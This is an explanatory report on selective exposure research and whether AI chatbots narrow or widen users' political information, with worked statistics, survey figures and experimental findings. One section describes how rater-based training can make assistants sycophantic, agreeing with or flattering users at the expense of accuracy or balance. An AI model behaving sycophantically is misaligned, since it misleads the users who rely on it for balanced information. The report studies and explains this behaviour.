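# Selective exposure and AI assistants: whether people avoid opposing views, and whether chatbots narrow or widen what they hear

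## What selective exposure is and how an AI assistant could affect it

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that supports one's existing views more often than information that challenges them. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied it since the 1950s, first in people's choices of newspapers and broadcasts and later in their choices of websites. They still disagree about how strong the tendency is and how much it matters outside the laboratory. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have renewed the debate because they write a new answer for each person, often in terms close to that person's own.

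Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control. Anna, a tenant who supports the measure, asks an assistant, "How does rent control help people stay in their homes?" Ben, who owns two flats and opposes it, asks the same assistant, "Why does rent control lead to housing shortages?" Anna reads about stable neighbourhoods and fewer evictions, while Ben reads about landlords selling their properties and builders moving to other areas. Every sentence in both answers may be accurate, and both people may become more certain of their views. Whether the assistant has narrowed or widened what they hear depends on four things that are easy to confuse.

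One source of narrowing is the question itself. Both questions presume one side of the answer, so researchers would call them directionally narrow queries. If Anna had asked what effects rent control has, she would probably have read about shortages too. Any narrowing here comes from her, though she may not have intended it, since people tend to ask about what they have in mind.

Ben also chose a source when he turned to the assistant, and the effect of that choice depends heavily on what he would have read instead. Even a one-sided answer may give him a new argument if the alternative was a landlords' newsletter, but the same answer leaves him with less than a local paper that quotes both sides. He can also choose sources within the conversation by asking for material from particular outlets.

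An assistant can answer within the premise of Ben's question or add what tenants' groups would reply. If it has information about who Anna and Ben are, it can also give them different answers to identically worded questions.

The last step is the effect on belief. A strong opposing argument might persuade Ben a little, leave his view unchanged, or annoy him. An audit, a study that puts controlled questions to an AI system and scores the answers, cannot show which of these happens because it doesn't measure how readers respond.

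The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. Claude linked to voter guides and went through the races. Taylor wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Taylor had chosen both the aim and the kind of source, so the one-sidedness of the material began with her, but Claude added the recommendation of one candidate over another.

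### The terms

Information is *congenial* if it supports what a person already believes and *opposing* if it challenges those beliefs. *Selective avoidance* means actively turning away from opposing information, which is a stronger claim than selective exposure. If Anna picks up the tenants' leaflet first but still reads the landlords' one afterwards, she shows a preference for her own side without avoiding the other.

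*Confirmation bias* is the wider tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. It can occur even when the material is balanced. For example, Ben may read both halves of an answer and a week later remember only the half about shortages.

An *echo chamber* is a setting in which a person hears mostly their own side, whoever caused it. A *filter bubble* is a narrowing caused by an algorithm's tailoring rather than by the person's own choice. If Anna asks one-sided questions for a month, she has created an echo chamber for herself. If she asks neutral questions and the assistant, having inferred that she rents, leaves out the landlords' case, she is in a filter bubble. The two can look the same from outside, but the remedies differ because a company has much more control over how its product tailors answers than over what people ask.

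*Attitude polarisation* means that opinions on issues move towards the extremes or further apart. *Affective polarisation* is growing dislike of people on the other political side. Either can happen without the other. For example, Anna and Ben could keep the views on rent control they held last year but like each other's political side much less.

Studies use different scales, such as minutes of reading, articles picked or ratings out of seven. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is called a *standardised effect* and is written as d or given in SD. In laboratory experiments, the average preference for congenial information is roughly d = 0.36. Suppose 1,000 people rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would like to read an article that agrees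 with them, and another 1,000 rate an article that disagrees with them. If the SD in each group is 20 points, d = 0.36 means the averages are 7.2 points apart, say 57.2 for the article that agrees and 50 for the one that disagrees.

If ratings in each group follow a bell curve, the two groups overlap by about 86%. About 64% of the people offered the agreeable article rate it above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no preference. When one person is picked at random from each group, the one with the agreeable article gives the higher rating about 60% of the time. The preference is real across many people, but nobody could detect it reliably by watching one reader.

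### How an assistant comes to tailor its answers

*Personalisation* means changing an assistant's answers according to what it has been told, remembers or infers about the user. Social media feeds use an older kind, which selects existing items based on the user's past behaviour. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, a study of news use in Germany, contrasts this with generative AI, which composes new text in response to the user's input. An assistant can therefore start tailoring its answers with a new user's first message.

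A language model builds its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Ben's prompt contains a claim, that rent control leads to shortages, and a request for the reasons. A list of reasons is a likely continuation and, on its face, a helpful one. The model can produce it without knowing anything about Ben's politics. The model can also pick up a user's tone. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* lists a tendency to mimic users' sentiment among the technology's risks.

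Many assistants also let users state their preferences in custom instructions, a note that the software gives the model with every conversation. Ben might write "I'm a landlord, keep it practical" with tax questions in mind, but the software would also include the note when he asked about the ballot measure.

Memory can have a similar effect without any such note. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports that ChatGPT's memory system uses earlier conversations to tailor later responses, even when the user never asked it to remember anything in particular. A passing mention of an employer may affect the answer to a later question about whom to vote for. Even with memory switched off, models often have access to the user's full name, general location and usage data. In the centre's audit, memory moved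 ChatGPT's answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

The remaining influence is training, which shapes what a model does with whatever it learns about a user. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly ask raters to judge which of two answers is better. They train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. If the raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the procedure rewards agreement along with clarity and accuracy. This can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Developers can counter this by instructing raters to mark flattery down or by training directly for even-handedness, so the procedure alone does not determine how sycophantic an assistant will be.

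Personalisation and sycophancy can each occur without the other, though public discussion often links them. An assistant that knows Ben is a landlord could use that fact to explain how the measure would affect the owner of a two-flat, or to pick out the tenants' arguments he is least likely to have heard. An assistant with no memory can still agree with everything in a user's message.

### Why an assistant might narrow what people hear, and why it might widen it

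The pessimistic hypothesis is that assistants flatter people and so cut them off from opposing views. A partisan newspaper is written for many readers and will sometimes print things that a particular reader dislikes, whereas an assistant writes for one person, who can correct its emphasis until they like the answer. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* points out that users can limit their news to preferred topics and leave out whatever they find burdensome. It presents this partly as a benefit, since it might bring back people who find the news exhausting, but people could also use it to avoid hearing from the other side. The study also raises the possibility that a convenient, conversational source leaves people feeling fully informed, so that they see less need to look elsewhere. If so, a slight slant in each answer would matter more, because people would encounter little else to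 offset it.

The optimistic hypothesis is based on how people choose sources. Ben may never open a tenants' union website, however good its arguments are, because he knows who runs it. An assistant isn't tied to one side in that way. It is trained on a very wide range of text, it can set out mainstream and opposing arguments on request, and people often perceive machines as more neutral and objective than humans. For Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, researchers built an AI voter guide on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, and tested it during the 2024 campaign in an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. But it was built for this purpose and used vetted material, so a general assistant might not earn the same ratings.

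In *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, Shin (2026) analysed a national survey of 2,954 Americans from October 2025 and found almost no party gap in chatbot use: 19% of Democrats, 22% of Republicans and 20% of independents had got political information from one in the past week. Trust in traditional media differed sharply by party, with more than half of Democrats trusting them most of the time or more, against roughly a quarter of Republicans. Trust in chatbots was low in both parties. Only 12% of all respondents trusted chatbots' political information most of the time, and more than half almost never did. Even if people don't see an assistant as partisan, they may not trust it enough to take an opposing argument from it seriously.

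The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about the answer and the other mainly about the source. Ben could get an answer that leans slightly his way and still find more of the tenants' case in it than in anything else he reads. A neighbour who already reads two newspapers with different politics would get less of the opposing view by relying on that answer instead. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what assistants replace, and for whom.

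### How many people ask assistants about news and politics

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used AI chatbots and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Searching for information was the most common of the uses listed, at 42%. Fewer got news from chatbots: 15% of adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, according to Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026). Only 1% said chatbots were their preferred way to get news.

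Estimates for politics vary much more. CITP put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at between 8% and 40%, depending on the wording of the question. The low figure matches *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which drew on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. The high figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) gives a similar figure to the high one. In its survey, 56% of 1,000 adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves around 44% who do so at least occasionally.

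Growth in use cannot explain the gap, because the 8% figure is the more recent one. The two questions cover different things. Van Green counted people who were using chatbots at the time for information related to one set of elections. Someone who had asked ChatGPT in the spring how tariffs work could truthfully answer no to that question and yes to Verasight's. Questions that include planned use give figures between the two. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, while 10% had used or planned to use it to decide how to vote.

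Estimates also depend on which answers an analyst counts as use. In Haner's data, 3% of adults get news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes and 20% rarely, so the same responses can support a headline figure of 3%, 15% or 35%. It also matters whether people were looking for political information. About a fifth of Shin's respondents had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, but only a third of those, or roughly 7% of adults, said they had used one to find information about politics. That is close to Van Green's figure. Others had been checking current events or had come across politics while doing something else.

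These numbers probably understate contact with AI-written political text, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of adults see them at least sometimes. The Substack newsletter caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reported a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 62% Google Search. People who search may therefore see an AI answer without having chosen an AI source, though it is unclear how many political searches bring up a summary.

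People who use chatbots for politics tend to be more engaged with it already, while the optimistic hypothesis depends most on reaching those who are less engaged. In the 2024 German survey, people with more political interest, more trust in news and richer news diets used generative AI more for political information. In caucusai's poll, 9% of voters undecided about the congressional elections expected to consult a chatbot about candidates, against 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. But younger voters were more likely to expect to do so (21% of those under 35, against 8% of those over 65), so the habit may spread as they grow older and keep it.

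## Theories of why people avoid or seek opposing information

Ben might leave the tenants' leaflet unread because it would make him uncomfortable, or because he thinks tenants' groups get their facts wrong. An observer would see the same choice either way. The reason matters for AI assistants because Ben could trust the information if it came from a source he considers neutral, but he might still find it uncomfortable.

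### Cognitive dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger made selective exposure a prominent topic with his theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. Two things that a person knows or believes are *dissonant* if one of them, taken alone, implies the opposite of the other. For example, smokers' knowledge that smoking damages health is dissonant with their knowledge that they smoke, because the health damage alone would imply not smoking. Festinger proposed that dissonance is unpleasant and that, much as hunger drives people to eat, dissonance drives them to reduce it and to avoid information that would add to it.

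Dissonance depends on how important the beliefs are and what share of them conflict. Suppose Anna has signed a petition for rent control. Three of her beliefs, with importance weights of 4, 2 and 1, support signing. A fourth, that builders may leave the city, has a weight of 3 and counts against it. By weight, the conflicting share is 3/10, or 30%. A new argument for rent control with a weight of 2 would lower the share to 3/12, or 25%, while an opposing argument of the same weight would raise it to 5/12, or 42%. Anna therefore has a reason to read the first argument and skip the second. Festinger conceded that nobody can list all of a person's relevant beliefs, so these numbers only illustrate the theory.

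The theory also predicts when people won't avoid opposing information. Before a decision, they should look at all sides fairly impartially, since they have no choice to defend yet. If they feel little dissonance, it gives them no reason to seek or avoid anything. Dissonance can't grow stronger than a person's resistance to changing whichever of the conflicting beliefs or behaviours is easier to give up. Someone close to that limit may seek out opposing information to go past it, change their mind and end the conflict. If Anna already half regrets signing, she may read the landlords' leaflet to settle the matter.

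These exceptions make the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure dissonance separately from the choice of reading. Otherwise, they can attribute avoidance to moderate dissonance and a lack of avoidance to very high or very low dissonance. Festinger thought most of the early data on people's media choices could have other causal explanations. Kiil's *Looking for relief* reports that direct tests have been very rare and have generally not supported the theory. It proposes that people choose information to regulate their emotions more broadly.

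### Defending a view and getting it right

Later psychologists kept the idea that people defend their views but added a competing motive. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, distinguish *defence motivation*, the desire to protect one's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, from *accuracy motivation*, the desire to judge things correctly. What a person reads depends on which motive is stronger at the time.

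Defence of a view should be stronger when people have committed to it, for example by arguing for it in public, when the issue touches their deepest values, or when the view has recently been challenged. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Dieter Frey, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, then had to read material that either supported or opposed their decision. Those who read opposing material afterwards showed a stronger preference for material that agreed with them than those who read supporting material.

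Confidence should have the opposite effect to commitment, because people who think they can refute a challenge have less to fear from it. But confident people are often committed as well, so a study that measures only one of the two could get a misleading result.

Accuracy should matter more to people when being right brings a reward, such as a prize in an experiment. Wanting to be accurate can even lead them to prefer opposing information. People preparing for a debate need to know their opponents' arguments, while people writing an essay in defense of their own view need arguments that support it. A debater may read the other side only to rebut it, so reading opposing views is not always a sign of openness.

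The wish to feel validated can also conflict with the wish to feel good. In *Miserable But Validated* (Hillman, 2024), participants chose between negative articles that supported their views and positive articles that challenged them. They leaned towards the negative articles, though they expected this to worsen their mood. The preference was stronger when participants learned that the social consensus was against them, and when other players excluded them in a computer ball-tossing game. These results fit a defence motive better than the idea that people read congenial news to cheer themselves up, though people may be defending their sense of belonging as well as a belief.

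### Why a truth-seeking reader may trust the side that agrees

Readers who want only the truth can still favour sources that agree with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model readers who cannot check a news outlet's quality directly and so judge it by its reports. These readers can reasonably doubt an outlet whose report surprises them, just as they would doubt a thermometer that showed 40°C on a snowy day.

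Suppose Anna thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a housing policy works. A new outlet is equally likely to be accurate, in which case its reports are right 90% of the time, or noise, in which case they are right 50% of the time. An accurate outlet would report "works" with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

while a noise outlet would do so with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the outlet is accurate:

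- after it reports "works", 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60
- after it reports "fails", 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

The unwelcome report lowers Anna's belief that the policy works from 0.80 to 0.63, but it also lowers her trust in the outlet.

Suppose she reads two such outlets, and one reports "works" while the other reports "fails". The reports cancel out, so her belief stays at 0.80. But she now thinks the outlet that reported "works" has a 0.55 chance of being accurate, and the other a 0.26 chance. Ben, who started with a 0.2 probability that the policy works, reads the same two reports and assigns 0.55 to the outlet that reported "fails" and 0.26 to the other. If each of them has time for only one outlet next month, they will choose different ones, even though neither is trying to avoid discomfort.

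A news outlet that wants a reputation for quality can gain by slanting its reports towards what its readers expect. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can leave everyone worse off, including the readers. A company could face a similar incentive if users judge its AI assistant by whether the answers sound right. Later researchers have built Bayesian models of sycophantic assistants.

The slant should be less severe when readers get independent evidence about what is true. If Anna and Ben both learn for certain that the policy failed, each should think there is a 0.64 probability that the outlet that reported failure is accurate, and a 0.17 probability that the other outlet is. People get evidence this clear every day about weather forecasts but rarely about rent control, so misplaced trust in a political source can last for years.

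### Pleasure and pain from beliefs

In the Bayesian model, Anna would never pay to avoid a free report, since at worst she could read it and disregard it. But some people do pay. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that offered participants tests for two herpes viruses. 5% gave up $10 to avoid getting their result for type 1, and 16% did so for type 2, which most participants considered more serious.

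Golman and colleagues call avoidance active if a person knows that the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. Skipping a newspaper with opposing views often doesn't meet this definition, because the person may prefer to spend the time on something else.

One explanation is that beliefs bring pleasure or pain directly, apart from their use in making decisions. Investors look at their portfolios less when the stock market is down, which economists call the ostrich effect. When the market is up, they are more likely to log in several times over a weekend, though trading is closed and there is nothing new to see.

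This account implies that people should avoid opposing information more often in politics than in private decisions, where they can use it. Suppose Ben would pay $5 to escape the discomfort of reading the tenants' case. If he is deciding whether to sell a flat, and reading it has a 10% chance of saving him from a $1,000 mistake, it is worth $100 to him, so he should read it. If he is only deciding how to vote, and his vote has a one in 100,000 chance of settling the matter, a correct vote is worth just 10 cents to him even if the right result is worth $10,000. He loses almost nothing by avoiding the tenants' case, but a city full of voters who do the same may choose badly.

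People may also misjudge how much discomfort opposing views will cause them. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, ran five studies with 2,455 participants in total. The first three compared how bad people expected to feel with how bad they felt. Clinton voters overestimated how unpleasant they would find watching Donald Trump's inaugural address and reading statements by Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators. They made it because they underestimated how much they would agree with their opponents.

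In the last two studies, correcting these forecasts reduced selective exposure by 24–34%. That is a large change for such a simple intervention, but most of the selectivity remained, so mistaken forecasts are only part of the explanation.

Researchers still disagree about why opposing views are unpleasant. A review by Minson and Dorison compares three explanations: a threat to the self arising from dissonance, reluctance to make a mental effort, and *naive realism*, the illusion that one sees the world objectively. People under this illusion tend to think that anyone who disagrees must be ignorant, irrational or biased. Minson and Dorison find the strongest evidence for naive realism but call for more systematic research. In a talk, Dorison and Minson (2019) said that dissonance theory implies that disagreement makes people anxious, while naive realism implies that it makes them angry.

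### Not hearing the other side, and having learned to distrust it

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates two situations that look alike from outside. One is the *epistemic bubble*, in which a person's network leaves out relevant sources, perhaps by accident. Someone who gets the news from friends chosen for being fun may never come across a good argument from the other side. People in a bubble can also become overconfident, because they count their friends' agreement as confirmation even though they picked friends who were likely to agree.

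Nguyen reserves the term "echo chamber" for a community whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. Because the term usually has a broader meaning, this report calls the phenomenon "learned distrust" for clarity. Members of such a community may hear opposing arguments every day but dismiss them because trusted insiders have told them that outsiders are dishonest or malicious.

Learned distrust can even lead people to treat opposing evidence as support for their beliefs. If a leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, each denial confirms the prediction and makes the leader look more reliable. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring at a pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to police. Members of the online forum that had spread the theory concluded that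 he was a paid actor.

The Bayesian example shows why the two situations need different remedies. When Anna gave a new outlet even odds of being accurate, one report that the policy fails lowered her belief in it from 0.80 to 0.63. If her friends had convinced her that the outlet had only a 5% chance of being accurate, the same report would lower her belief only to 0.79. If they had convinced her that it was deceptive and right only 30% of the time, the report would raise her belief to 0.90. Exposure helps someone who has simply missed an argument, but it can have almost no effect, or backfire, on someone who distrusts the source. That person first needs a reason to trust someone outside the group, and Nguyen thinks this may require rebuilding much of their belief system.

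The argument is mainly conceptual, and Nguyen doesn't estimate how many people are in either situation. The argument does limit what studies of media use can show. Records of people visiting both sides' websites are evidence against bubbles, but they can't show whether those people believe anything they read there.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each theory can explain why people prefer to read things they agree with, so researchers can better tell the theories apart by changing the conditions. The table shows what each theory predicts for people who already hold a firm view.

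| Explanation | Reward for accuracy | Opposing source gains a better reputation | Neutral messenger makes the same argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Little change, or more avoidance because the issue matters more | More avoidance, because the argument is harder to dismiss | Little change, because the argument still conflicts with the view |
| Defence against accuracy | Less avoidance, and a preference for opposing material if it is useful | More avoidance if defence is stronger, less if accuracy is | Little change if defence is stronger |
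| Bayesian trust | More careful reading, but the same preferred source | Less avoidance | Less avoidance if the messenger seems more accurate |
| Pain from beliefs | Less avoidance once the reward exceeds the pain | More avoidance if the argument is likely to persuade | Little change |
| Learned distrust | Little change | Little change if outsiders vouch for the source | Less avoidance only if the messenger doesn't count as an outsider |

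The theories disagree most sharply about how people respond to a credible opponent. Such an opponent is a bigger threat than a weak one if people mainly want to defend their views, but is worth hearing if they mainly want the truth. Some evidence favours the defence explanation. In a 1969 study by the psychologist Aaron Lowin, people chose more opposing material when it looked easy to refute, and the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found that people had a weaker preference for information that supported their views when the information on offer was of low quality.

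A reward for accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could work by outweighing pain or by strengthening the accuracy motive. It may also fail to remove bias. Golman and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants read the materials of a legal case, predicted the judge's ruling, and were paid for accuracy. Some learned before reading whether they would negotiate for the plaintiff or the defendant, and others afterwards. Those who knew their side first made far more biased predictions. Their assigned role was not evidence about who was right, so different prior beliefs cannot explain the gap. However, the experiment tested how people interpret material they had to read, and different motives could govern what people choose to read.

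Dorison and colleagues' results suggest another test, changing only what people expect to feel. If Ben learns that the tenants' case will annoy him less than he expects, and he then reads more of it, his trust in the tenants' union hasn't changed, so expected discomfort must have been part of why he avoided it.

AI assistants make it easier to test how changing the messenger affects avoidance, since researchers can attribute the same text to a party, a newspaper or an AI. If Ben reads the tenants' case from an assistant but not from the tenants' union, distrust of the union probably explains part of his avoidance. If he skips both, he may dislike the argument whoever makes it, or he may distrust the assistant too, as many of the Americans in Shin's survey would. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to measure his trust in each source before offering him the text.

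## Laboratory experiments on what people choose to read

Psychologists usually study selective exposure by offering people a short list of articles and recording which ones they pick. Some studies first ask participants for an existing opinion, on abortion for instance, or whether they smoke. Others have participants form an opinion during the experiment by judging a defendant in a mock trial. Participants then see titles or summaries, most often two that support their view and two that oppose it, and say which they would like to read. The experimenter compares the number of supporting and opposing choices. Some studies instead ask participants to rate or rank the articles, or time how long they spend on each one.

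In the *Refugees in the media* experiment, participants saw four newspaper headlines in random order. Two were friendly to refugees, including one that said migrants would improve growth prospects, and two were hostile, including one about ISIS fighters among refugees. After each headline, participants could read the full article or skip to the next headline.

The reading list that experimenters give participants has to include both sides. If Nixon's supporters read fewer attacks on Nixon than other people do, they may be avoiding criticism, or they may read less news of every kind. An experimenter who offers them equal numbers of articles attacking and praising him can tell which explanation is right.

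### The dispute of the 1960s

Early experiments gave Festinger's theory little support. In 1965 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports and concluded that laboratory results were as likely to contradict the predicted preference as to confirm it. Some of the contrary results came from their own experiments, including one by Freedman that year in which participants preferred opposing information by almost 1.5 standard deviations.

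Sears and Freedman accepted that audiences mostly hear their own side. In *Selective Exposure to Information* (1967), they treated whether people psychologically prefer supportive information as a separate question. People can end up with information they agree with because of where they work or whom they know, a pattern called *de facto selectivity*. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* lists education, occupation and social connections among the causes Sears and Freedman had in mind.

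Suppose Ben sides with landlords, and eight of every ten leaflets that reach him come from landlords' groups. If he picks leaflets at random, 80% of what he reads will match his views, even though he has no preference for either side's leaflets. If he is about twice as likely to pick up any given landlords' leaflet as any given tenants' one, the share rises to roughly 89%. In this example, most of the imbalance comes from which leaflets reach him.

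In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) describe how Sears and Freedman reinterpreted a classic study of the 1940 US presidential election. The study had found that Republicans read mainly pro-Republican media, while Democrats read both sides equally. Sears and Freedman pointed out that the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much on the campaign, so voters had more pro-Republican material to read. After allowing for this, they judged the Democrats more selective.

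In the mid-1980s, reviews by John Cotton (29 reports) and Dieter Frey (34 reports) revived the claim that people prefer information that supports their own side. They concluded that this preference appears under certain conditions, such as strong commitment to a view. They also argued that experimenters need to control for whether the information is new to participants or useful for a coming task, since people like both. If the opposing article is less familiar, some participants will choose it for its novelty, which can hide a preference for their own side.

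### The 2009 meta-analysis

The average preference of d = 0.36 mentioned earlier comes from a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, which combined the results of 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants in 300 separate groups. Meta-analyses usually give more weight to the more precise studies. The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from 0.34 to 0.39. A second method, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, gave an average of 0.38 with a wider interval of 0.32 to 0.44.

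Hart and colleagues convert the average into an odds ratio of 1.92 and describe people as almost twice as likely to select congenial information. The size of the difference depends on whether people can take both articles or only one. If they can take only one of two, about 66% will take the congenial one. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, similarly told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three. But if people can take both articles, and half of them take the opposing one, the same odds ratio means that 66% take the congenial one, which is only 1.3 times as many.

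The results varied far more than chance would explain. Among the 300 groups, they ranged from −1.50, a very strong preference for opposing information, to 3.32, an even stronger preference for agreeing information. Hart and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that strengthen or weaken the preference for agreeing information. The table shows their results from studies that directly compared different levels of a condition, so other differences between studies are less likely to explain the effects.

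| Condition | d when high | d when low | Number of groups (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.15 | 54, 9 |
| Relevance to the person's values | 0.80 | 0.33 | 6, 6 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | 0.11 | 6, 6 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 | 0.53 | 30, 20 |
| Quality of the congenial information | 0.55 | −0.01 | 8, 8 |
| Quality of the opposing information | 0.38 | 0.13 | 8, 8 |

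Most of these differences fit the idea that people are defending a view, but several rest on few groups. The evidence that people avoid credible opponents more than weak ones is especially fragile, because the gap between 0.38 and 0.13 could easily be chance under the method that lets the true effect vary between studies. Personal stakes, such as a prize for a correct decision, made no clear difference. The preference was 0.22 with stakes and 0.28 without.

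Usefulness had the clearest effect. Participants preferred congenial information by 0.54 when it was more useful for a task, and opposing information by 0.39 when that was more useful. In a 1973 experiment by Hillis and Crano, supporters of abortion rights who had to prepare a talk opposing those rights preferred anti-abortion material by 1.26. But only 11 groups in the meta-analysis had more use for opposing information, and four of them came from that experiment. Expecting a debate led participants to prefer opposing information in some studies, but not in a 1967 study by Clarke and James.

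The length of the list also matters. Fischer and colleagues (2008) compared lists of two and ten pieces of information under seven sets of conditions. In all seven, participants' preference for information that agreed with them was stronger with ten pieces, and with only two they usually favoured the opposing piece. Hart and colleagues suggest that a long list may overload people, who then use a simple rule such as distrusting whatever disagrees with them.

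The average of 0.36 would be too high if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Small studies with weak effects would then be missing from a graph of effect size against sample size. Hart and colleagues found no such gap, and a check on the overall distribution of results also showed no sign of bias. Effects were not consistently weaker in unpublished work. The average was 1.00 in dissertations and theses, 0.28 in other unpublished documents, and 0.35 in journal articles. Hart and colleagues suggest the long controversy may have made editors willing to print null results. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, since 93% of the groups came from journals and widely scattered results make gaps harder to see.

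The participants are a bigger reason for caution, because 84% of the groups consisted of university students and nearly all the studies came from North America or Germany. The 13 groups that were not solely university or high school students had a stronger preference, averaging 0.66. The average for political topics was 0.46, so the overall average may understate how selective adults are about politics.

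### Seeking support and avoiding challenge

A person who chooses an article they agree with over one they disagree with may be seeking agreement, avoiding disagreement, or both. In *Echo chambers online?*, Garrett (2009) separated these motives by measuring how much a news story supported the reader's views and how much it challenged them as two independent quantities, since one story can do both.

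Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan news sites, AlterNet on the left and WorldNetDaily on the right. Each participant chose a political issue, saw the headline, source and a short excerpt for each of five recent stories about it, and ticked as many as they wanted to read. They then rated, on separate scales from 2 to 10, how much they expected each story to support and to challenge their position. They had 15 minutes to read stories they had ticked, while software recorded the time spent on each.

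Expected support had a much larger effect than expected challenge. If a reader had a 50% chance of ticking a story, four extra points of expected support would raise that chance to about 73% by Garrett's estimates, while four extra points of expected challenge would lower it only to about 44%. The effect of challenge was also weak enough that it might have been due to chance.

Once people had opened a story, those who found more opposing material in it spent longer reading. Four extra points of challenge would lengthen a 100-second reading to about 143 seconds, while four extra points of support would lengthen it to only about 108. Garrett sees this as a sign of willingness to engage with other views but notes that people also read opposing arguments slowly because they are looking for flaws.

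About three-fifths of these committed partisans described themselves as strong ones, so it is striking that they avoided so little. They rated the stories after choosing among them, so some may have described a story as supportive because they had already chosen it, which would exaggerate the effect of support.

An experiment by Frimer and colleagues seems to show much stronger avoidance. They asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal everywhere in the country, then entered them in a draw for $10. Participants could either read eight statements by the other side and keep their chance at $10, or read eight by their own side and have the prize reduced to $7. Of the 202, 63% chose their own side's statements, as did 62% of the 245 people in a replication.

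The choice cost participants less than $3 on average, because they gave up that amount only if they won. Nobody told them the odds, but with a one in 200 chance of winning, the average cost would be 1.5 cents. The experiment also had no neutral reading option, so some participants may have paid to enjoy reading their own side rather than to avoid reading the other.

In a later study, Frimer and colleagues used undecided voters as a neutral comparison. Before Canada's 2015 election, the researchers asked people how interested they were in hearing why others supported the Conservative leader or the leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP). Compared with undecided voters, supporters of both parties were more interested in hearing from their own side, by a little over 0.7 standard deviations. NDP supporters were also less interested in hearing from the other side, by 0.65 standard deviations.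 Conservatives were not significantly less interested, though the study included only 28 of them.

People can prefer to hear from their own side without being averse to hearing from the other, as ratings from the 2016 US campaign show. On a scale from −100 (very uninterested) to 100 (very interested), Trump's supporters averaged 65 for hearing from other supporters and 20 for hearing from his opponents. His opponents averaged 21 for their own side and −29 for his supporters. The gaps are similar, at 45 and 50 points, but only his opponents were averse to hearing from the other side. People also preferred to hear from those who agreed with them about Coke and Pepsi, which suggests that part of the preference has nothing to do with protecting political beliefs.

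### Left and right

Some psychologists expected conservatives to avoid opposing views more than liberals would, because studies had linked conservatism with dogmatism and a stronger need for certainty. In the $10 experiment, 64% of supporters of same-sex marriage and 61% of opponents chose their own side's statements. Across all their studies, with about 2,400 participants, Frimer and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives both preferred like-minded views, each by roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

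Individual studies sometimes found a difference between left and right, but not always in the same direction. Romney voters were slightly more selective than Obama voters about hearing why people had voted as they did in 2012, while in Canada the left was more selective. The combined results rule out a large difference but not a small one, since they allow for a gap of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. They also come from online volunteers in two countries, who were asked mostly about social issues and elections. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and Clark, 2018), a meta-analysis of partisan bias more broadly, compared liberals and conservatives and found bias on both sides.

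### Demand for slanted news

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation that people prefer sources that share their views because they consider them more accurate. To do this, they showed people directly that a newspaper had left out facts. The study had more than 7,000 respondents, who had voted for Biden or Trump in 2020.

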